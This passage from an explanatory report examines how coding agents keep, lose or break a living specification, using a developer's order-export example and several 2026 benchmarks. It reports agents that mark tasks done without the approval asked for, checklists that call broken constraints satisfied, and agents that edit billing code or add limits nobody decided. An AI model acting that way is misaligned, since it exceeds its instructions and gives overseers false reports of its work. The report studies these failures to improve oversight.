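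The 98.3% figure is partly a result of how the researchers counted. Most of the files have only one recorded commit, partly because moving a file hides its earlier commits, and a file with one recorded commit can have only one recorded author. Still, about nine in ten files with more than one recorded commit have a single author, so short histories don't fully explain the pattern.

The person named on a commit may also have written none of the spec's text, since agents drafted the specs of nearly all the interviewees. If our developer's name were the only one in the history, her team would know that she had saved the file, but not whether she or anyone else had read the line about the row cap.

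### When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests

If one agent wrote the specification, code and tests, they may agree because they contain the same mistake.

The delta spec for our developer's reversal contained a scenario that began with "an order that the customer has cancelled". She had only said "cancelled orders", which could also include orders the shop cancelled because an item was out of stock. If the agent has read her too narrowly, it will write code that marks only the orders customers cancelled. It will then test the code with one such order, and the test will pass. A reviewer who compares the code with the spec will miss the mistake too, because the two match.

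If the spec misstates the decision, running more tests based on it won't reveal the error, and neither will a new session or a different model that has only the spec to work from. Agarwal and colleagues describe this danger, and some of their interviewees insist that an agent must never review its own implementation. That is good advice for finding coding errors, but a separate reviewer needs a source other than the agent's text to notice that the spec is wrong about the decision.

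A person can set or check the conditions for accepting the work. In the interviews, 11 of the 21 participants defined acceptance criteria or tests themselves, or reviewed those the agent had written. Two of these 11 described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. With so few people, the difference could reflect the kind of work they did, and Agarwal's team notes that it doesn't prove these habits prevented any defects.

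The person also has to read what the agent asks them to check, and many of Aporia's users didn't read its tests closely. Our developer would find a few rows from a real export easier to judge than tests. If the agent showed her an ordinary order, one cancelled by the customer, and one cancelled by the shop, she would see that the shop-cancelled order had no mark.

She could also compare the export with the accounts, as she did in the original session. The agent didn't write the accounts, so they don't depend on how it understood her request. If the marked orders in the export don't add up to the cancellations in the accounts, either the agent misunderstood her or the accounts are wrong, and she can find out which.

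## Whether the record keeps pace with the session

A specification helps during a long session only if somebody updates it about as fast as the developer makes decisions, and only if the agent follows it. Either condition can fail on its own. Our developer's agent could follow an outdated entry that leaves out cancelled orders, or it could read the correct entry and still omit them from the export.

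### How far the record falls behind

A simple model, worked out for this report and not taken from a published source, gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose the agent updates the record after every k decisions. The number of unrecorded decisions starts at 0 after each update and rises by one with each decision, reaching k − 1 before the next update. On average, (k − 1)/2 decisions are in the chat but not yet in the record.

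Updates also miss some decisions altogether. If a session contains D decisions and the updates capture a share r of them, D(1 − r) are missing at the end. If a share s of all decisions reverse an earlier one, then on average sD(1 − r) of the missing decisions are reversals, and the old entries they should have replaced remain in the record although they are now false.

Here are the results for a session with 12 decisions, a capture rate of 0.75 and a reversal share of 0.25:

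| | Update at session end | Update after every four decisions | Update after each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions waiting during the session, on average | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Decisions missing afterwards | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Old entries that are false afterwards, on average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In this model, updating the record more often shortens the wait but leaves the final record just as incomplete. Only a higher capture rate improves the final record. At a capture rate of 0.9, for example, it would lack 1.2 decisions and contain 0.3 old entries that are false.

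A delay in recording a decision does little harm while the agent still has the whole conversation in its context window, because it can read the decision there. The delay matters if the harness compacts the conversation, the session ends unexpectedly, or a colleague's agent starts work from the spec before the decision is recorded.

Timing could also affect the capture rate. Right after a decision, the developer is there to confirm the wording, and compaction hasn't removed anything. At the end of the session, the agent can see which decisions still stand. The model rests on the untested assumption that these advantages cancel out.

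The value of 0.75 for r is the closest to a measurement because it matches the share of requirements that SessionFarmer fully covered in work spanning several sessions. However, SessionFarmer read finished transcripts and had the final code to compare them with. The value for s is an assumption, although reversals made up a similar share of the work in later sessions in the same study.

The figure of 12 decisions is also an assumption, and probably a high one for an ordinary session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group as *Programming by Chat*, covers 20,574 sessions. The median session had three user messages in code editors and five in command-line tools. The longest 5% had more than 25 messages in editors and more than 59 in command-line tools, so 12 decisions are more plausible in those sessions. With four decisions,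 the model gives one missing decision per session and one false entry in every four sessions.

The average number of false entries, 0.75, depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the record contained every decision that was later reversed. If it contained only 75% of them, the average would fall to 0.56. The second is that updates miss reversals no more often than other decisions. If they missed half of the three reversals instead of a quarter, the average would double to 1.5.

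### Recording too much

An agent can also raise its capture rate by writing down nearly everything the developer says. Suppose she remarks that a blue mark on cancelled orders might look nice, then never mentions it again. If the agent writes "The mark is blue", a later agent will keep the colour and a reviewer may reject a grey mark, although she never decided on the colour.

These entries add up quickly. Suppose her session has 27 messages, 12 of which each settle something. At a capture rate of 0.75, the agent records nine of those decisions. If it also turns one in five of the other 15 messages into a requirement, the record gains three entries that nobody decided.

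Frequent updates probably make this worse, because an agent that writes immediately may record ideas the developer later drops. As a compromise, the agent could save each apparent decision immediately as "proposed" and have the developer confirm the list at a natural pause, such as before a commit. The list would survive compaction, but passing remarks wouldn't become requirements unless she approved them.

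The stronger objection to over-recording is that it creates false requirements, since there is less evidence that surplus entries distract agents from the important ones. In *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adding neutral messages to a request lowered the success rate by 4.0 percentage points, but the plausible range just included zero. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found that the number of constraints in a research brief didn't predict how far models departed from it.

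### When requirements arrive in stages

An accurate record still has to affect what the agent does. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Philippe Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that models perform worse over several turns in many domains, and that restating the earlier context recovers some of the loss, according to *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). This seemed a good reason to keep a living specification, which could provide that restatement.

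Later experiments with coding agents complicate this. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 current models on the same 61 tasks, presented in three ways with identical final requirements and tests.

| How the user gave the requirements | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% |
| In stages | 51.6% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% |

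All 12 models did better when they received the requirements in stages than when they received them all at once. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, completed 59.0% of tasks with all the requirements at once, 68.9% with them in stages, and 72.1% when it also received failure reports.

The full requirements had nothing missing or out of date, which is the best case for capture, yet the models completed only two tasks in five. In the staged versions, the agent had more turns and could concentrate on one addition at a time. A team could get a similar benefit without withholding any of its spec, by asking the agent to implement the complete record in parts.

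The tasks also illustrate why somebody has to keep updating a spec. Of the 147 groups of requirements that arrived after the first stage, 85 depended on new information from the user or on a later discovery, so even a careful author couldn't have included them at the start.

Once the agents had this new information, they implemented the requested behaviour on the first response 77.3% of the time. They were less reliable at keeping everything working together. In later checks, 11.4% of requirements that had already passed were failing. When agents received reports of failures in a stage, they got the whole stage working within two attempts only 15.4% of the time.

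Feng's tasks only add or clarify requirements, so they can't show how agents handle a reversal like our developer's. SpecPath includes reversals. It took five changes from public software projects and gave agents the same final requirements through different histories, such as a direct request or an old rule followed by its replacement. The agents read the whole history before they began coding.

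The success rate was 78.8% for the direct request and 81.1% when the history included an explicit replacement, so on average the agents had no more trouble with a clear reversal than with a direct statement. In one failed task, the code had to raise an error if a required password or key was missing, but the agent kept the behaviour that the user had explicitly replaced.

Wu and colleagues place more weight on a different result. In 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct request, it failed with at least one of four equivalent histories. These failures don't by themselves show that the history made a difference, because agents vary from run to run. An agent with an independent 79% chance of success on each attempt would fail at least one of four attempts about 61% of the time. Just repeating the requirements also produced more failures than replacing one did, 19 compared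 with 8.

### When the agent builds on its own work

SpecPath starts every run from clean code. In a real session, our developer's agent has already written an export that leaves out cancelled orders, and must change that code without breaking anything else.

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to this situation. It has 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each, and every task includes at least one correction and one conflict with an earlier requirement. After each round, tests check all the requirements that still apply. The run stops at the first failure, and every later round scores zero.

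Claude Opus 4.6 passed 78.9% of rounds when it started each one from correct code written by somebody else. When it built on its own code, it scored 44.0%, even with the best of four attempts counted. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, because an agent that fails in round three also loses credit for rounds it might have passed. Opus 4.7 had the best score on its own code, 54.0%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the gap is more informative than the scores.

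Eleven of the 13 agents did best on the four tasks that put lasting requirements in project files, such as a specification. Opus 4.6 scored 100% on these tasks and 33.1% on tasks where the user's short follow-up messages depend on the earlier conversation. Written records may help, but the four tasks may also be easier, since the comparison is between different tasks rather than the same tasks with and without a file.

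Huang's team more directly tested the effect of restating requirements. For each of 542 small Python exercises, they gave six older models the same sequence of eight requests, including adding input checks, then caching, then a new structure. After every turn, they reran the exercise's original tests. By the last turn, the code for 40% to 73% of the exercises, depending on the model, had lost some behaviour that had worked.

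The researchers then tried two remedies on two of the models. One added a recap before each new request, with a line about each earlier change, much like a short living specification. The other, a "verification gate", ran the tests after each turn. If more tests failed than before, it gave the model its last good version and one chance to try again. The table shows the share of tests that passed at the first and last turns.

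| Remedy | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% to 75.8% | 76.1% to 31.6% |
| Recap | 91.2% to 80.1% | 76.1% to 35.8% |
| Verification gate | 91.1% to 87.9% | 76.1% to 47.3% |
| Both | 90.5% to 87.0% | 76.1% to 42.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 finished higher with the recap, but it also started higher by chance. The recap reduced its decline only from 11.8 percentage points to 11.1, while the gate reduced it to 3.2.

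The explanation may be that forgotten requirements caused relatively few of the failures. The researchers classified 384 failures by hand and attributed 21.1% to lost context and 55.7% to new code that conflicted with earlier requirements. Often a new input check rejected something the program was supposed to accept. In our developer's export, the agent might add a check that every order has a payment date, which would remove orders cancelled before payment from the file. This could happen even with the rule about cancelled orders still in the agent's context.

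The gate had an unusual advantage because it used the same tests that determined the score. A team would have to write tests for its own decisions, and agents don't do this reliably either. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents built checks from written specifications. Their checks both caught the faulty program and accepted the correct ones in only 45% to 63% of 291 tasks. Someone still has to review the tests before the team relies on them.

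### Restating a rule and breaking it

Kruthof's benchmark, DriftBench, tests whether models break constraints they can still restate. Seven models each wrote research proposals from 38 briefs with fixed constraints. The user then asked for improvements, such as a more novel design or one more component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model there to restate the brief.

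The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, but many proposals no longer met the constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs that had a correct restatement but a broken or stretched constraint ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. The rates depend heavily on the judge, but adherence fell under both judges when the user kept asking for improvements.

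Most of the problems Opus found were stretched constraints rather than clear violations. Human raters who read some of the proposals found more violations than the model judge did, so the judge wasn't simply too strict.

Reminders had mixed results. When Kruthof had the models reflect on the brief twice during the conversation, the rate for Qwen3-235B fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, but the rate for Llama barely changed. The models' own checklists were even less useful. In 229 cases, a model's final checklist included a constraint that its proposal had broken or stretched. The models marked 223 of these constraints as satisfied and flagged none. So if our developer asks her agent whether it followed the spec, a confident "yes" is weak evidence that it did.

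These were research proposals, and some of the requests for improvement conflicted with the briefs. Kruthof also ran a small pilot with ten coding briefs but doesn't claim that the result extends to code. One model broke constraints in 16 of 20 coding runs under pressure, and in 19 of 20 without pressure.

The study of 20,574 sessions suggests that coding agents often break rules they have received. Tang and colleagues used a model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer's pushback showed that the agent had departed from an instruction or misunderstood what the developer wanted. In 38.33% of these episodes, the agent had violated an explicit constraint, for example by marking tasks as done without the approval the developer had asked for. The share was 49.49% in command-line tools and 32.26% in code editors.

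The 38.33% figure is a share of visible problems. It leaves out constraints that the agent followed, so it isn't the rate at which agents violate constraints.

The model attributed 73.68% of these violations to a failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received. It listed lost context as a cause in only 4.30% of all episodes. If those labels are right, better memory within the session would prevent few of the problems developers complained about.

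The labels are uncertain, though. The model chose the cause the experts agreed on 72% of the time, and the experts had initially agreed with each other on only 65% of cases. The category for failing to follow a received instruction also included cases that no other cause explained.

The 4.30% may also underestimate what a written record could prevent, because the model searched each session separately, and a record would be most useful when a decision is lost between sessions. Suppose our developer rejects a direct download on Monday and a new session's agent proposes it again on Thursday. Nothing in Thursday's conversation would show that the agent had lost a decision, so the study might classify the episode differently or miss it.

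### Experiments with a maintained record

The most direct test would be to give one group of agents a specification updated after every decision, give another group the original version, and compare the results. Two experiments come close to this.

In *When the Specification Emerges*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied how faithfully agents implement a specification that they receive gradually. They added ProjectGuard, which tracks the specification outside the conversation. With Claude Code, it recovered 90% of the loss in faithfulness, raising the number of components that fully matched the specification from 118 to 181 and reducing severe failures from 72 to 49.

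This is the best evidence here that maintaining a record can improve the work, and considerably more encouraging than Huang's result with recaps. ProjectGuard also tracks the project's structure, so the specification may not account for all of the improvement. More than two thirds of the severe failures still occurred with ProjectGuard.

*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou et al., 2026) has an agent keep notes on its current problem, findings and decisions, related files, and unfinished work. The paper compares this agent with ordinary Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5 for both.

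| Measure | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of related refactorings completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Checks passed on related imports, calls and documentation | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Bugs fixed in a separate set of tasks | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| Working tests broken while fixing those bugs | 16 | 23 |

StateHarness also searches for files that a change may affect, reminds the agent to use its notes, and sometimes starts another session to look for overlooked evidence, so the gains could come from any of these. The increase in broken tests suggests that better notes can help an agent get more done without making every change safer.

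These notes also contain the agent's own decisions, so a silent choice such as the row cap could persist through every later session.

Wu and colleagues suggest a ledger, closer to our developer's record, in which each requirement has an identity, a scope and a status such as active or superseded. They present it as an idea to test and propose comparing it with ordinary summaries of the same length. The test should include reversals, and the design of *SWE-Shift* (2026) would suit it because requirements may be added or withdrawn partway through a task.

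### Which failures a better record could prevent

A complete and current record would help with only some of the things that could go wrong in our developer's project.

| Failure | Could a better record prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A new session's agent restores the rule that leaves out cancelled orders | Yes, if the old entry is marked as superseded and the agent reads the record |
| The agent edits billing because compaction removed the instruction | Probably, if it reads the record again after compaction |
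| A colleague's agent proposes an option the developer already rejected | Yes, if the record includes rejected options |
| The agent adds the row cap without asking | Only if an entry already states how many orders an export must handle |
| The agent reads the billing rule and edits the module anyway | No, but a reviewer could use the entry to catch it |
| A new check drops some cancelled orders by accident | No, but a test based on the entry could catch it |
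| The developer realises she needs a refund column only after seeing an export | No, because she hadn't decided it yet |

In the first three cases, the agent lacks information that somebody could have written down. Writing it down should help most when work passes to another session or person, but few of these experiments measure that.

The row cap is different because there was no decision to capture. Tang and colleagues found that ambiguous or incomplete instructions contributed to 15.36% of the episodes they studied. In these episodes, having the agent ask a question would help more than keeping a more careful record of what the developer had already said.

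When the agent has the right information and still gets the work wrong, adding another reminder to the spec may not help much. The team can instead use the entry to build a check outside the agent's control, such as an automatic search of each commit's file list for billing files. That check would work whether or not the agent remembered the rule.
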